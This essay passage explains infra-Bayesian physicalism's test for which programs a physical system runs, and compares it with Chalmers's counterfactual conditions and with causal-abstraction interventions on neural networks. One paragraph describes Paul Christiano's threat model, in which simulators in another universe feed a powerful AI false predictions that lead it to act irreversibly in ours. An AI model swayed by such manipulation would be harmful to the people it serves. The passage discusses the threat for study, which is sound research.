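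Ogren, who presented the later version of the theory in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, proved a result in 2025 about cases where one program's presence depends on another's output. For example, a box might run a program S and then run P only if S returns 0. Under a hypothesis where P is present exactly when S returns 0, S must also be present if it has two possible outputs. We should expect this because the box has to compute what S returns to determine whether P runs. If S has three possible outputs, it may be only partly present, since the box has to compute whether the output is 0 but doesn't have to distinguish between the other two.

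### Properties of the transform

Kosoy and Appel offer an intuitive reading of their definition, in which the computational universe can change freely as long as the facts fixed by physics stay the same. But they say this reading was not their original motivation, and they justify the definition mainly by its mathematical properties.

The transform adds to a hypothesis without altering it. If we drop α from every triple in Br(Θ), exactly Θ remains (Proposition 2.1).

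Proposition 2.7 limits the size of α. A set paired with a physical state x can contain only computational universes that are possible together with x under the hypothesis. This is why 01 could not belong to the set for the lit lamp in the comparison example. The proof works the same way for any hypothesis. If α contained an impossible member, a swap that changed everything to that member would give positive probability to a pair that is impossible under Θ.

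For the comparing lamp, this limit gives the answer directly, because α can be as large as the limit allows. For the lamp with the stray current, both outputs are possible whether the lamp is lit or dark, so the proposition implies only that α is contained in {0, 1}, which is no information, while the full definition gives the figure of 0.4. Kosoy proves in Proposition 4.1 that the limit is exact for a large class of hypotheses. In the simplest of these, each physical state has a fixed weight, and the programs' outputs only determine which states can occur. The comparing lamp has this form, with a weight of 1 for each state, but the lamp with the stray current does not, because "lit" has probability 0.9 under one output and 0.3 under the other.

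The transform is also idempotent, which means that applying it a second time changes nothing. In the comparison example, we can replace "lit" with the set {00, 11} and "dark" with {01, 10}, and treat these sets as the physical states. Applying the transform to this new hypothesis gives the same sets again. Proposition 2.8 proves this for all hypotheses. If a second pass found more programs present, the first pass would have missed information contained in its own result.

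Kosoy also proves that the transform is continuous if all the sets involved are finite, so a tiny change in the lamp's probabilities cannot cause a jump in the probability that P is absent. Continuity can fail for infinite sets. Suppose a pointer stands at 0 centimetres if P returns 0 and at 1/n centimetres if P returns 1. The two positions differ for every n, so P is certainly present. In the limit the positions coincide, and the pointer no longer gives any reason to think P is present.

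### Averaging hypotheses

An observer who is unsure which hypothesis is true may average several of them, but the result can depend on when she does the averaging. Kosoy and Appel give an example that we can apply to the lamp. Suppose the observer knows that the box shows P's output but doesn't know whether the wiring is normal or reversed, so she gives each hypothesis a probability of one half. P is certainly present under either hypothesis.

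| | Lit if P returns 1 | Lit if P returns 0 | P is present with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal wiring | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reversed wiring | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the two hypotheses | 0.5 | 0.5 | at least 0 |

If she averages the hypotheses first, the connection between P and the lamp disappears, as it did for the box that tossed a coin to choose its wiring. If she applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis first and then averages the results, P is present with probability 1. The second answer is better here, since the box runs P under both hypotheses and she is only unsure how to read the lamp.

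Proposition 2.12 states that every average of results from the separate transforms belongs to the transform of the averaged hypothesis, which may also contain results that are not such averages. Averaging the hypotheses before applying the transform can therefore destroy a dependence between programs and physics, but it cannot create one.

Kosoy and Appel's theory avoids the loss by transforming each hypothesis separately, dropping the physical states and then averaging. Averaging first is hardly possible, because each hypothesis has its own set of physical states, and there is no direct way to average a distribution over lamps with a distribution over atoms. Proposition 2.13 supports this procedure. If we label every physical state with the hypothesis it comes from, which serves the same purpose as recording the coin toss, we get the same result whether we average before or after the other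 steps.

### How much the properties support the definition

We want a rule for finding programs in the world to have these properties, but a useless rule could also have most of them. One such rule always pairs a computational universe y with the set {y}. Under this rule, the physical world fixes the output of every program, so every program is always present, even in a box of gravel. Yet dropping α still gives back the original hypothesis, and the sets never exceed the limit in Proposition 2.7 because they contain only the true computational universe. The rule is also continuous, applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once, and averaging never creates a dependence.

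Proposition 2.6, which gives the highest probability of absence for a single program, does exclude this rule. The highest probability that P is absent is 1 for the gravel and 0.4 for the lamp with the stray current, but the useless rule gives 0 for both. The proposition is therefore stronger evidence for the definition than idempotence or the limit on α. However, it covers only one program with two outputs, when the observer is completely uncertain which output is correct. For several programs, support for the definition depends more on whether its results seem right in examples such as the comparing lamp.

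The later version of the theory also shows that the choice of rule is still open, since it uses a different transform, under which a program can count as certainly absent. In 2025 Ogren called for an axiomatic characterisation, meaning a list of properties and a proof that only one bridge transform has them all. Ogren expected this to either lead to a better definition or increase confidence in an existing one.

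## How an agent uses the test to find itself

Kosoy and Appel developed the output test to solve naturalised induction, the problem of how an agent can learn about the physical world while reasoning about itself as part of it. An agent, in their sense, is a program that receives observations, chooses actions, and has to work out from its observations what kind of world it is in. The standard mathematical models instead keep a fixed separation between the agent and its environment. Observations and actions pass between the two, and every hypothesis describes the world from the agent's point of view. Kosoy and Appel call this the Cartesian framework, after Descartes, who separated mind from matter.

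### The cost of bridge rules

The laws of physics alone do not predict camera images, so a Cartesian agent has to add bridge rules, which specify where in the universe the agent is and how physical quantities there translate into its observations. Other rules translate its actions into physical events.

An agent that prefers simple hypotheses gives less initial weight to a hypothesis that needs these bridge rules. AIXI, the best-known model of an ideal agent, halves a hypothesis's initial weight for every extra bit in its description. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rules probably take more bits than the laws of physics do. They also point out that rules for reading observations off a random clump of dust in space are about as long as rules for reading them off a robot's camera. A Cartesian agent therefore starts out considering itself about as likely to be the dust as the robot.

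Kosoy and Appel argue that the extra bits matter because practical learning methods can need far more evidence as hypotheses get longer. In their example, an agent earns a reward only when it enters the right password. Every extra binary digit doubles the number of possible passwords, so 20 extra digits make the search about a million times longer. The extra bits would do little harm to an ideal learner, which needs only about a thousand bits' worth of wrong predictions to catch up with any predictor that is a thousand bits long. A robot can collect that much evidence quickly.

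Kosoy gave Filan an example of another fault, one that more evidence would not fix. Somebody throws a towel over a robot's camera, and every pixel goes black. The robot can now consider two hypotheses. One is that physics continues as usual. The other is that physics is as usual until all the pixels are black, and then the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, changes. Both fit everything the robot saw before the towel landed. The second is only slightly longer, because "all pixels are black" is a very short description in the language of observations. So the robot has to take seriously the idea that a towel can change the laws of nature. A physicist would dismiss it, because stating the exception in the language of physics would require a very long description to single out one sensor on one machine.

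Cartesian agents also cannot ask where they came from, because they define everything in terms of their own observations and have no way to describe events before the first one. Evolution explains why people exist, and people also use the theory to predict, for example, that bacteria will become resistant to antibiotics.

Kosoy's last worry comes from an argument by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Intelligent beings in another universe might simulate a powerful AI system from ours and write its observations into a simple physical quantity there, such as the spins of electrons. The bridge rules for that universe would then be short. If they were 100 bits shorter than the rules for ours, the AI would consider it 2¹⁰⁰ times more likely that it was in the simulation, other things being equal. The simulators could then give it a false prediction that led it to do something irreversible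 in our world. Kosoy admitted that the scenario sounds absurd but said she finds it more convincing the more she thinks about it.

### From source code to expected observations

Alternatively, the agent can describe the universe from outside and then look for itself in it. The agent's source code, G, takes a history (the agent's observations and actions so far) and returns the next action. A program here includes its input, so G applied to two different histories makes two programs. An agent can obtain its own code by quining, a standard technique for writing programs that reproduce their own text.

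In Kosoy's example, an agent sees either a red room or a green one, then raises its left or right hand. G(red) is the agent's code applied to the sight of a red room. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent supposes first that G(red) returns "left" and then that it returns "right", and compares the physical world in the two cases.

Suppose the hypothesis describes a robot that runs G in a red room. The robot raises its left hand under one output of G(red) and its right hand under the other. The two resulting distributions have no outcome in common, so G(red) is certainly present and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see red. If the robot is in a green room instead, the hand it raises depends on G(green), and changing the output of G(red) has no effect.

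If we hold one program's output fixed while varying the other, and include the room's colour in the physical description, the same comparison gives the following distances for other hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Distance for G(red) | Distance for G(green) |
|---|---|---|
| One robot, in a red room | 1 | 0 |
| One robot, in a green room | 0 | 1 |
| One robot, in a room whose colour depends on a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
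| Two robots, one in each room | 1 | 1 |
| No robot | 0 | 0 |

As with the lamp, the test's result depends on how detailed the description is. If somebody has bolted the robot's arms down, only a description that includes its memory will show that the code is running.

The agent chooses a policy in advance, which assigns an action to every possible history. Unlike an ordinary learner, it does not delete hypotheses as evidence comes in. When it decides what to do on seeing red, a universe that never runs G(red) has no influence, because nothing there depends on the decision. A universe that runs G on every possible history also has little influence, because the agent will have every experience there whatever policy it chooses, so the choice hardly affects how well things go. Kosoy and Appel mention exceptions, such as an agent that cares only about its actions and not about what it observes,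 but consider them contrived.

This removes most of the towel hypothesis's advantage, because the agent now has to state the exception in physical terms. The simplest way to do so is to say that physics changes wherever G runs on a history of black pixels, which adds roughly the length of G to the hypothesis. The simulators also lose their advantage, since bridge rules no longer add to the length of the true hypothesis, although Kosoy and Appel say that such attacks remain possible.

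The test may only move the bridge rules into the hypothesis, which still has to connect programs with physics. If it does so by listing which robot's arm goes with which output of G, that list is a bridge rule. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* outlines a way around this. The hypothesis would connect physics only with programs that calculate physical quantities, such as one digit of a number in a quantum field theory. G would then be linked to physics mathematically, because a calculation of how the robot's arm moves has to agree with what the robot's code returns. The agent would also need an account of how its code came to run in that universe, which the paper calls a theory of origin. Nobody has formalised one, so the claim that bridge rules become unnecessary still depends partly on work that hasn't been done.

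A Cartesian agent might also discover this way of thinking by itself. Kosoy told Filan that AIXI could not, because the hypothesis has to include the agent's source code, and AIXI is uncomputable and has no finite code. An agent with access to a suitable computer might be able to do so. She thinks predicting what such an agent ends up believing would still require the theory.

### Which memories the agent answers for

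To choose a policy, the agent has to suppose that it follows each one and compare the results. Kosoy and Appel reject the obvious method, which is to suppose that G returns what the policy prescribes on every history, because the agent would then be responsible for every run of its code, including runs that somebody starts with invented memories.

A robot might plan to test a bridge and cross only if the test finds it sound. In one world that the robot considers possible, it never reaches a bridge, but somebody runs its code on an invented memory of a successful test and causes a disaster if the code returns "cross". Crossing after a successful test is a bad policy in that world. Because the same policy governs both the simulation and the real bridge, a robot that really has tested a sound bridge may refuse to cross it. More testing would not help, since a simulator can invent any memory,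 so an agent like this can never rely on what it has learned.

Their "fair" counterfactual, Definition 1.5, restricts the agent's responsibility. As before, y is the true computational universe and α the set that the physical facts leave open. A history h counts as real if it meets two conditions:

1. Wherever h records that the agent took action a after an earlier history g, G(g) returns a in every member of α.
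2. h is consistent with y, so the agent's computer has displayed only correct results.

The agent follows a policy if, in y, G returns the action it prescribes on every history that counts as real. On all other histories, the agent treats its output as a fact about the world that it does not control.

The first condition applies the output test to each earlier step. For example, a robot might remember seeing red, raising its left hand and then seeing green.

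| What the physical facts fix about G(red) | Status of the memory | Does the robot answer for its next action? |
|---|---|---|
| It returns "left" | real | yes |
| It returns "right" | the robot did something else | no |
| Nothing | the step need not have run anywhere | no |

The second condition has the same purpose. The theory gives the agent a computer on which it can run other programs as experiments, but the agent could learn nothing from them if the test depended on what the agent would do after seeing false results.

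Filan asked whether sleep or general anaesthesia would break the chain. Kosoy replied that the gap does not matter if the sequence of observations and actions resumes where it stopped, because the continuity is logical, not physical. By the same reasoning, a simulation produces a history that counts as real if somebody runs the code from its first observation onwards and feeds in each action it actually returns.

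Kosoy and Appel call the definition tentative. When they published it, they had proved only one result in its favour: what a policy requires depends only on how it acts in histories it could have produced. They hoped that theorems about learning would eventually justify the rest.

### Presence without number

The test shows that G(red) runs, but not how many times. If a second robot runs the same code in a second red room, the distance is still 1 and α does not change, because the second run determines nothing new about any program's output. According to the opening summary of *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, what exists depends on whether a computation runs anywhere in the universe, in any way.

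This puts the theory on one side of a dispute in anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact of one's own existence. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a universe contains one copy of an agent or ten, all with the same observations. Filan described two camps on how likely the agent should consider each universe. One considers them equally likely. The other weights each universe's probability by its number of copies, which gives the universe with ten a probability of 10/11. Filan suggested that the output test cannot distinguish the two universes, and Kosoy agreed.

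She defended this by arguing that the number of copies is not well defined. Two servers in different rooms that run the same AI program look like two copies, and moving them into one room shouldn't change that. But a single computer that calculates every byte twice, to guard against errors from cosmic rays, does much the same physical work as the two servers, and it is unclear whether it runs two copies or one. A computer with thicker wires raises a similar difficulty. It uses more matter to run the same program, so anyone counting copies must decide whether it contains more of the AI.

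The argument shows that counting copies has no sharp boundary, but not that the numbers are meaningless. "Heap" has no sharp boundary either, yet ten heaps of sand are more than one. A defender of counting could also accept the conclusion about the wires and weight each run by the amount of matter involved. But they would have to choose between mass, energy and number of components as the measure. That choice looks arbitrary, and the output test doesn't require it.

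The number of copies still makes a difference in some cases. Copies separate as soon as their observations differ, so ten robots that read ten different room numbers are running ten programs. An agent can also care about a larger program that represents a whole society, and a society of ten identical people is a different program from a society of one. But the theory does not weight branches. If nine robots see red and one sees green, both G(red) and G(green) are certainly present, and nothing in the test makes red nine times as likely. For a selfish agent, Kosoy and Appel tentatively judge such a world by its best-off branch. People who think that numbers matter will probably find this the hardest part to accept.

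### An application to quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics is a hard case for any theory of how to find observers in a physical description, because physicists disagree about what the description implies for observers. The Born rule gives the probability of each result when somebody measures a single quantity, or observable. Quantum mechanics gives no joint probabilities for observables that nobody can measure together, such as position and momentum.

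Kosoy proposed that every observable has a value, that the Born rule determines the probabilities for each one separately, and that there is complete Knightian uncertainty about how the values are correlated. She told Filan in 2022 that she believed this would reproduce the usual predictions with one universe and ordinary randomness, though she had only sketched a proof. The account gives up locality, the principle that distant events cannot influence each other instantaneously, but she thinks it remains compatible with special relativity.

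*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, written with Kosoy's guidance, tests the idea on a toy model. The agent consists of a policy and a memory tape that records its observations and actions. The agent and its environment evolve together under the ordinary quantum law, and observations do not interrupt this evolution. The agent is completely uncertain about its own policy. The bridge transform then determines which histories contain the agent. The paper compares the answers with the Copenhagen interpretation, under which each observation collapses the quantum state to a single result.

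The two do not agree exactly. In the smallest counterexample, the agent measures a particle that has two possible results, "up" and "down", each with probability 0.5, and then takes action 0 or 1. Under the Copenhagen interpretation, "up" fails to occur with probability 0.5. To apply the output test to the agent that saw "up", the paper takes the policy of always choosing action 0 and compares it with policies that choose action 1 after "up". One observable of the combined system has these probabilities:

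| Result of the measurement | Always action 0 | Action 1 after "up" | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

The overlap is 1/3, so the agent that saw "up" is absent with probability at most 1/3. By symmetry, the same is true of the agent that saw "down", so both are present together with probability at least 1/3, which the Copenhagen interpretation never allows. The paper therefore describes its model as a form of many-worlds interpretation, in which different results of one measurement can both be real. This conflicts with what Kosoy expected in 2022, at least for agents with few actions. The paper leaves open whether exact agreement returns as the number of actions grows.

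The two interpretations still agree in weaker ways. If the Born rule makes an observation very unlikely, the highest probability that the agent is absent from it is close to 1, and if the observation is very likely, that probability is close to 0. The interpretations also agree about how well an agent can do in the long run, provided it can always get from any situation to any other. They can differ when the first measurement permanently commits the agent to one course, and the physicalist agent then tends to give more weight to the better outcome.

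The toy model and a collapse theory also lead to different policies in a version of Wigner's friend, a thought experiment in which one physicist, the friend, measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory while another, Wigner, measures the whole laboratory. A friend who thinks her observation collapsed the state will sometimes choose a different policy from one who thinks the laboratory kept evolving without collapse, and the toy model supports the second friend's policy.

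These results depend on strong simplifications. The model assumes the Born rule rather than deriving it. It separates agent from environment by hand, which the theory was meant to avoid. It includes only the programs that make up the agent's policy, and it stipulates how the policy affects physics, whereas a full account would need a theory of origin. So the model shows that the output test can be applied to quantum systems with reasonable results, but it does not yet show an agent finding itself in a quantum universe.

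### Finding the people an AI should help

Kosoy's proposal for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, uses the same test to find people. It was originally called PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). The AI system treats agents as programs and uses the bridge transform to work out which of them the universe runs. It then looks for its precursors, roughly the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. The system's users should be among them. It infers from their programs what they want and acts accordingly. If the test picked out the wrong programs, the system would serve the wrong agents. Kosoy renamed a later version Physicalist Superimitation, and more recently Computational Superimitation. She hopes people will eventually build superintelligent AI on this basis, but only after they have developed the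 theory much further and checked its assumptions thoroughly.

### The missing learning guarantees

An agent that can find itself in a hypothesis still has to learn which hypothesis is true. Theorists measure how well it does this by regret, the difference between how well the agent does and how well it would have done had it known the truth from the start. A regret bound is a proof that this difference stays small. Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel had not proved any, but she expected simple ones to hold. If an agent loses almost nothing by running an experiment that reveals which universe it is in, it should do about as well as if it had known from the start. The same should hold for a mathematical question that the agent can settle with little computation.

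About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy reported little progress on its open problems because she had mostly been working on regret bounds for simpler infra-Bayesian agents. In later notes she argued that no general guarantee of learning about the physical world is possible, since some worlds contain traps, which are mistakes an agent cannot recover from. She proposed a more modest target, in which the agent would learn facts about computable mathematics by running programs on a simulator, then use them to write a second program that deals with the outside world. Her criterion requires regret to vanish as computing time grows, even among only the cases in which the agent exists. It ignores the side effects of the experiments, because an agent that had to account for them could not experiment freely.

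This defines success but does not prove that any agent achieves it. Ogren's April 2025 revision does not supply that proof. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a regret bound for a physicalist agent, which also leaves the fair counterfactual without the justification Kosoy and Appel hoped to find.

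## The rival test: changing inputs and inner states

An older rival to the output test changes a system's inputs and inner states rather than the program's correct output. Under this intervention test, a system runs a program if its physical parts correspond to the parts of the program's states, and if those parts would have followed the program's rules from any state and on any input. Engineers do something similar when debugging a circuit. They enter another number or force a memory cell to a chosen value, then check whether the rest of the machine responds as designed.

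### What the rock would have done

Putnam maps a rock's total states over seven minutes onto the sequence ABABABA. Chalmers accepts that the rock went through this sequence, but objects that "A leads to B" is a rule that has to hold on more than one occasion. If the rock runs the automaton, it must go from physical state a to physical state b however it got into a. He compares this with the law of gravity, which would not be a law if it held only between 12:00 and 12:07 today because of unusual conditions.

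The rock fails this requirement even for the transitions it actually made. Wind and sunlight affect it, so a slightly different breeze at 12:03 could have pushed it into a total state that belongs to neither a nor b. Putnam argued that a mathematically omniscient being could work out the rock's next state from its present one. But this being would also need to know what the surroundings do during the next minute, and Chalmers requires a rule to get from one state to the next without that information.

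The rock also fails for transitions it never made. Most automata have rules that a particular run doesn't use, such as "C leads to D" in a run that only alternates between A and B. Putnam's construction assigns no state of the rock to C, so no fact about the rock makes it true that C would have led to D.

Putnam had already answered a related objection about what would have happened if the rock had not been in state a. He replied that such counterfactuals depend on how similar other possible worlds are to ours, and that this kind of similarity is too vague to rely on. Chalmers says his own conditionals avoid the problem because they cover all (or perhaps most) situations in which the system is in state a, whether or not these resemble the actual one.

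### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that his reply is weaker than it looks. Suppose the rock contains a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that reliably goes through a series of states whatever the surroundings do. A dial is any part, such as a scratch on the surface, that has many possible settings and stays in the one it is given.

In one automaton, A and B alternate, and C and D alternate. When the dial is at 1, we read odd clock states as A and even ones as B, and when it is at 2, we read odd states as C and even ones as D. The dial is at 1, so the rock alternates between A and B. If somebody had set it to 2, the rock would have alternated between C and D, as the rules require. Every conditional therefore holds, including those for transitions that never happened. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, as long as the clock keeps entering new states.

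This matters for P, the program that checks whether 91 is prime, because its input is part of the program. Seen as a whole, a run of P is a single line of seven stages with no branches, and a box with a clock and a dial passes the test for it. The intervention test can exclude this box only if it covers the general procedure on other inputs or the separate parts of P's states.

Inputs make the test stricter, because an automaton with inputs can go to different states from the same starting point, while a clock goes through the same states whatever the input. But Chalmers finds that triviality returns if the system also keeps a record of all its inputs. In one of his examples, a simple machine returns 0 on every input, while a complicated one works out whether the input is a prime number and then returns 0 either way. If we add a dial and a list of every input received to the simple machine,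 each history of inputs leaves it in a different physical state. We can label that state with the state the complicated machine would have reached after the same history. All the conditionals then hold, so the simple machine counts as testing for primes. Chalmers calls the result counterintuitive but sees no way around it for automata of this kind.

It also revives Putnam's point about behaviourism. Two people who would behave identically in all circumstances would run the same automaton if each carried a video camera and a dial in a pocket.

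### States with independent parts

The automata so far have states without inner structure, and Chalmers thinks this is why it is so easy to show that a rock runs them. He replaces them with combinatorial state automata, whose states are lists of components, like the cells in a computer's memory. The rules determine each component's next value from the current values of all the components and any input. To run such an automaton, a system must have a distinct physical region for each component, and the regions must follow the rules in every combination of their states.

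A two-bit counter shows how much this adds. It goes through 00, 01, 10, 11 and back to 00. The right bit flips at every step, and the left bit flips only if the right bit is 1. We can divide a rock into two halves. Over four minutes, the left half goes through states l1 to l4 and the right half goes through r1 to r4. We generously assume that each half is a perfectly reliable clock. We read l1 and l2 as 0, l3 and l4 as 1, r1 and r3 as 0, and r2 and r4 as 1.

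| State of the two halves | Reading | The counter's next state | What the rock does next | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1, r1 (actual) | 00 | 01 | l2, r2 | 01 |
| l2, r2 (actual) | 01 | 10 | l3, r3 | 10 |
| l3, r3 (actual) | 10 | 11 | l4, r4 | 11 |
| l1, r2 (supposed) | 01 | 10 | l2, r3 | 00 |
| l2, r1 (supposed) | 00 | 01 | l3, r2 | 11 |

The mapping fits the actual run perfectly, but it fails if we suppose that the right half had been a minute ahead or behind. If we read the fifth minute as 00 again, the rock's left bit is wrong in 8 of the 16 possible combinations, and its right bit is never wrong.

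No other reading of the states would help. When the left half is in l1, the right half can be in a state that reads as 0 or one that reads as 1. The counter's left bit must stay the same in one case and flip in the other, but the left half moves to l2 in both, and l2 can have only one reading. To follow the counter's rule, the left half would have to respond to the right half, but the two are independent clocks. The halves of a real rock do exchange heat and pressure, but that influence would have to match the counter's rule for every combination of states.

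Chalmers found one way to defeat even this version. In his example, every component of a system stores, at every step, a complete record of what all the components held before. Each new state then has a unique history, so we can label it with whatever the automaton requires. With three components, the records triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer than at the start. No realistic system could store such long records, but Chalmers still thinks a correct definition should exclude the example. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but leaves open how to define this requirement precisely.

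The robust mapping account in Anderson and Piccinini's *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024) requires physical states to carry exactly as much information about the evolving computation as the computational states they stand for. This seems to exclude systems that keep complete records, because their physical states preserve the whole history of a run, most of which the program's own states have usually lost.

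The requirement of distinct regions also causes trouble for computers with virtual memory, which move a stored value from place to place and keep track of it with pointers, so the value has no fixed region. But if we drop the requirement, "the left bit" can be any collection of total states of the rock, and a clock and a dial are again enough for the rock to count as running the program. Chalmers suggests either a looser condition of independence or a two-stage definition, in which the computer runs a larger automaton that includes the pointers, and the larger automaton is related mathematically to the smaller one.

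Brown, in *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation*, objects that these automata represent algorithms poorly, partly because they can perform any computation in a single step. A rule can make a component's next value depend in any way on the whole current state, so an automaton could go straight from 91 to the answer without dividing anything. A system that matches this automaton need not match P. Anyone who cares about the method has to write the divisions into the automaton first.

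Some critics reject the whole approach because they doubt that transitions which never happen can matter to a mind. Tim Maudlin argued this in 1989, and Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* directed a similar objection at Chalmers.

### Swapping an inner state

Geiger and colleagues keep the idea that a system must mirror a program's causal structure, but they state it in the language of causal models. A causal model is a list of variables together with a mechanism for each one, which determines its value from the values of others. Both the program and the physical system have to be described in this way. The program is a causal abstraction of the system if intervening on the system and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the program:

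τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the model of the system, i is an intervention on it, and H is the program. The map ω turns an intervention on the system into one on the program, and τ turns the system's final state into a state of the program.

Researchers can carry out the intervention test on an artificial neural network because they can read and overwrite every inner state. The usual experiment is an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input and record an inner state. They then run it on a different input, replace the same inner state with the recorded one, and check whether the output changes as the program requires.

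Suppose a program adds three numbers by adding the first two and then adding the third to the result. On 1, 2 and 3, the intermediate sum is 3 and the output is 6. On 4, 5 and 7, the intermediate sum is 9 and the output is 16. If we replace the intermediate sum in the first run with the 9 from the second, the program returns 9 + 3 = 12. We can make the same swap in three machines that all add correctly, in the part of each that is supposed to hold the intermediate sum.

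| Machine | Part's value on 1, 2, 3 | Part's value on 4, 5, 7 | Output on 1, 2, 3 after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the first two numbers first | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Adds the last two numbers first | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Stores the sum of the first two but adds all three separately | 3 | 9 | 6 |

Only the machine in the top row passes. The one in the bottom row holds the right number at the right time, but its output doesn't depend on that number. The experiment changes the stored values because reading them would not have revealed whether the output depends on them.

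An intermediate result may also be spread over several parts. Suppose an adder has two wires. One carries the intermediate sum plus three times the third number, and the other carries the intermediate sum minus the third number. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the wires carry 12 and 0, and the output is half their total, 6. Neither wire holds the intermediate sum of 3, but we can recover it by adding three times the second wire to the first and dividing by 4. To change it from 3 to 9, we add 6 to both wires, which gives 18 and 6 and an output of 12. So this adder passes the test if we may recombine its wires.

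Geiger and colleagues call such a recombination a translation, and they count a system as running a program if the program is a causal abstraction of some permitted translation of the system. They report that networks need this freedom in practice. In earlier work, a network learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both are mismatched. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. The researchers could not find these comparisons in any set of individual neurons, but they found them after applying a rotation, a simple linear recombination, to the neurons' values.

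The result then depends on which translations we permit. If we permit all of them, the adder in the bottom row of the table passes after all. We treat its stored sum as one variable and the difference between its output and its stored sum as another. To set the intermediate sum to 9, we now have to overwrite the stored value and also rebuild the output unit so that it computes 9 plus the third number. The output is then 12, as required. Geiger and colleagues construct a logic circuit with this structure and acknowledge that many people would deny that it runs the step-by-step algorithm. In the adder, the intervention itself supplies the missing addition, much as the person who labelled the gravel supplied the divisions.

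### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove how far this freedom goes. With unrestricted translations, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every neural network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
2. No layer of the network loses any information about the input.
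3. In every layer, some setting of the neurons leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network already solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that insert values from other runs, including runs that have themselves undergone swaps. In the mathematical model, a neuron's value is a real number with unlimited digits, so a single number can identify the complete state of a layer. The proof recodes each layer so that every new variable identifies that complete state, which is enough to determine any intermediate result the algorithm might need. Swaps create new combinations of these variables, and for each combination the proof selects a setting of the original neurons that leads to the output the algorithm requires, which Assumption 3 guarantees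 is possible.

This is close to the system of complete records that Chalmers worried about. His version needed components that grow without limit, but a single real number can hold any amount of information. A neuron's value on an actual chip has at most a few dozen bits, so the proof does not directly apply to physical machines.

Sutter and colleagues therefore also tested whether such translations can be learned. They trained a small network on the task with two pairs, then compared using no translation, linear translations, and non-linear translations computed by a second, reversible neural network. They measured how often the output matched the algorithm's after a swap. With linear translations, the match for the two algorithms that compare objects within pairs fell sharply in the network's third layer, which would normally suggest that the comparisons happen earlier. With non-linear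 translations, this match was nearly perfect in every layer.

They then tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". They looked for an algorithm that first determines the order in which the names appear and then picks the name. They also tested untrained networks with random weights.

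| Network | Algorithm | Swaps with the right result, non-linear translation |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, trained | Compare within pairs, then compare the results | nearly all |
| Small network, random weights | The same | over 80% |
| Small network, trained | Copy the first object, then compute the answer in one step | about 50% |
| Language models, random weights | Determine the order of the names, then pick one | 100% |

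The results for random weights go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. They are the clearest evidence that something is wrong with unrestricted translations. A random network cannot complete the sentence about the mango. It gives the right name only after the translation has rewritten its inner state, so the ability must come from the translation, which the researchers had trained to produce these answers. The largest model in the study, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet a sufficiently complex translation matched it to the algorithm at every stage. With linear translations, the match improved roughly as the model's performance did, and came close to perfect only once training was complete.

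The translations also worked on new sentences, so they had not simply memorised their training examples. But they failed when the sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how a network stores information. Allowing only linear translations avoids the problem, but networks may store some things non-linearly, and the researchers know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in a translation.

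### The reply

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition. In their view, a translation that satisfies the definition gives perfect control over the system in the program's terms, because somebody can change one step and leave the others alone, and a causal account of running a program should require nothing more. They think people object to the strange cases because those cases lack a good explanation. A claim that a system runs an algorithm should help predict what the system will do on untried inputs and after further training, and an artificial translation doesn't help with either.

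Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If she really compares the pictures within each pair and then compares the results, she should be able to do the task with arrows as soon as she can tell up from down. We have no reason to expect this if her success depends on some other arrangement that we merely redescribe in those terms. The failure on new names fits their argument well. They also cite work in which linear translations helped predict how language models would behave on altered versions of a task.

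Their suggestion that the translations are hard to find is less convincing. They write that reversible neural networks could not learn them, but in the task with two pairs this was true of only one of the three algorithms, the one that copies the first object. Reversible networks learned the translations well for the other two algorithms and for the language models.

The reply suits researchers who want to understand a network, since they can choose whichever description predicts best, but it helps computationalists less. If having a mind depends on which programs a system runs, and every sufficiently large network that gives the right answers runs every algorithm for producing them, then only the answers matter. This is the behaviourism Putnam derived from his own argument. To avoid it, computationalists need a restriction on translations that doesn't depend on anyone's interest in prediction.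 Allowing only linear translations might turn out to be right for language models, but it is hard to see why the existence of a mind should depend on linearity.

### Where the two tests part

In the intervention test, we suppose only things that could happen, whereas the output test requires us to suppose something impossible. But a different input makes a different program, so the intervention test applies to the general procedure, while the output test can be applied to P alone.

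The intervention test also requires someone to decide where the system ends, describe it as a causal model and propose a mapping. The results above show that the test's outcome depends heavily on the mapping. The output test relies instead on a hypothesis that already relates programs to physical events.

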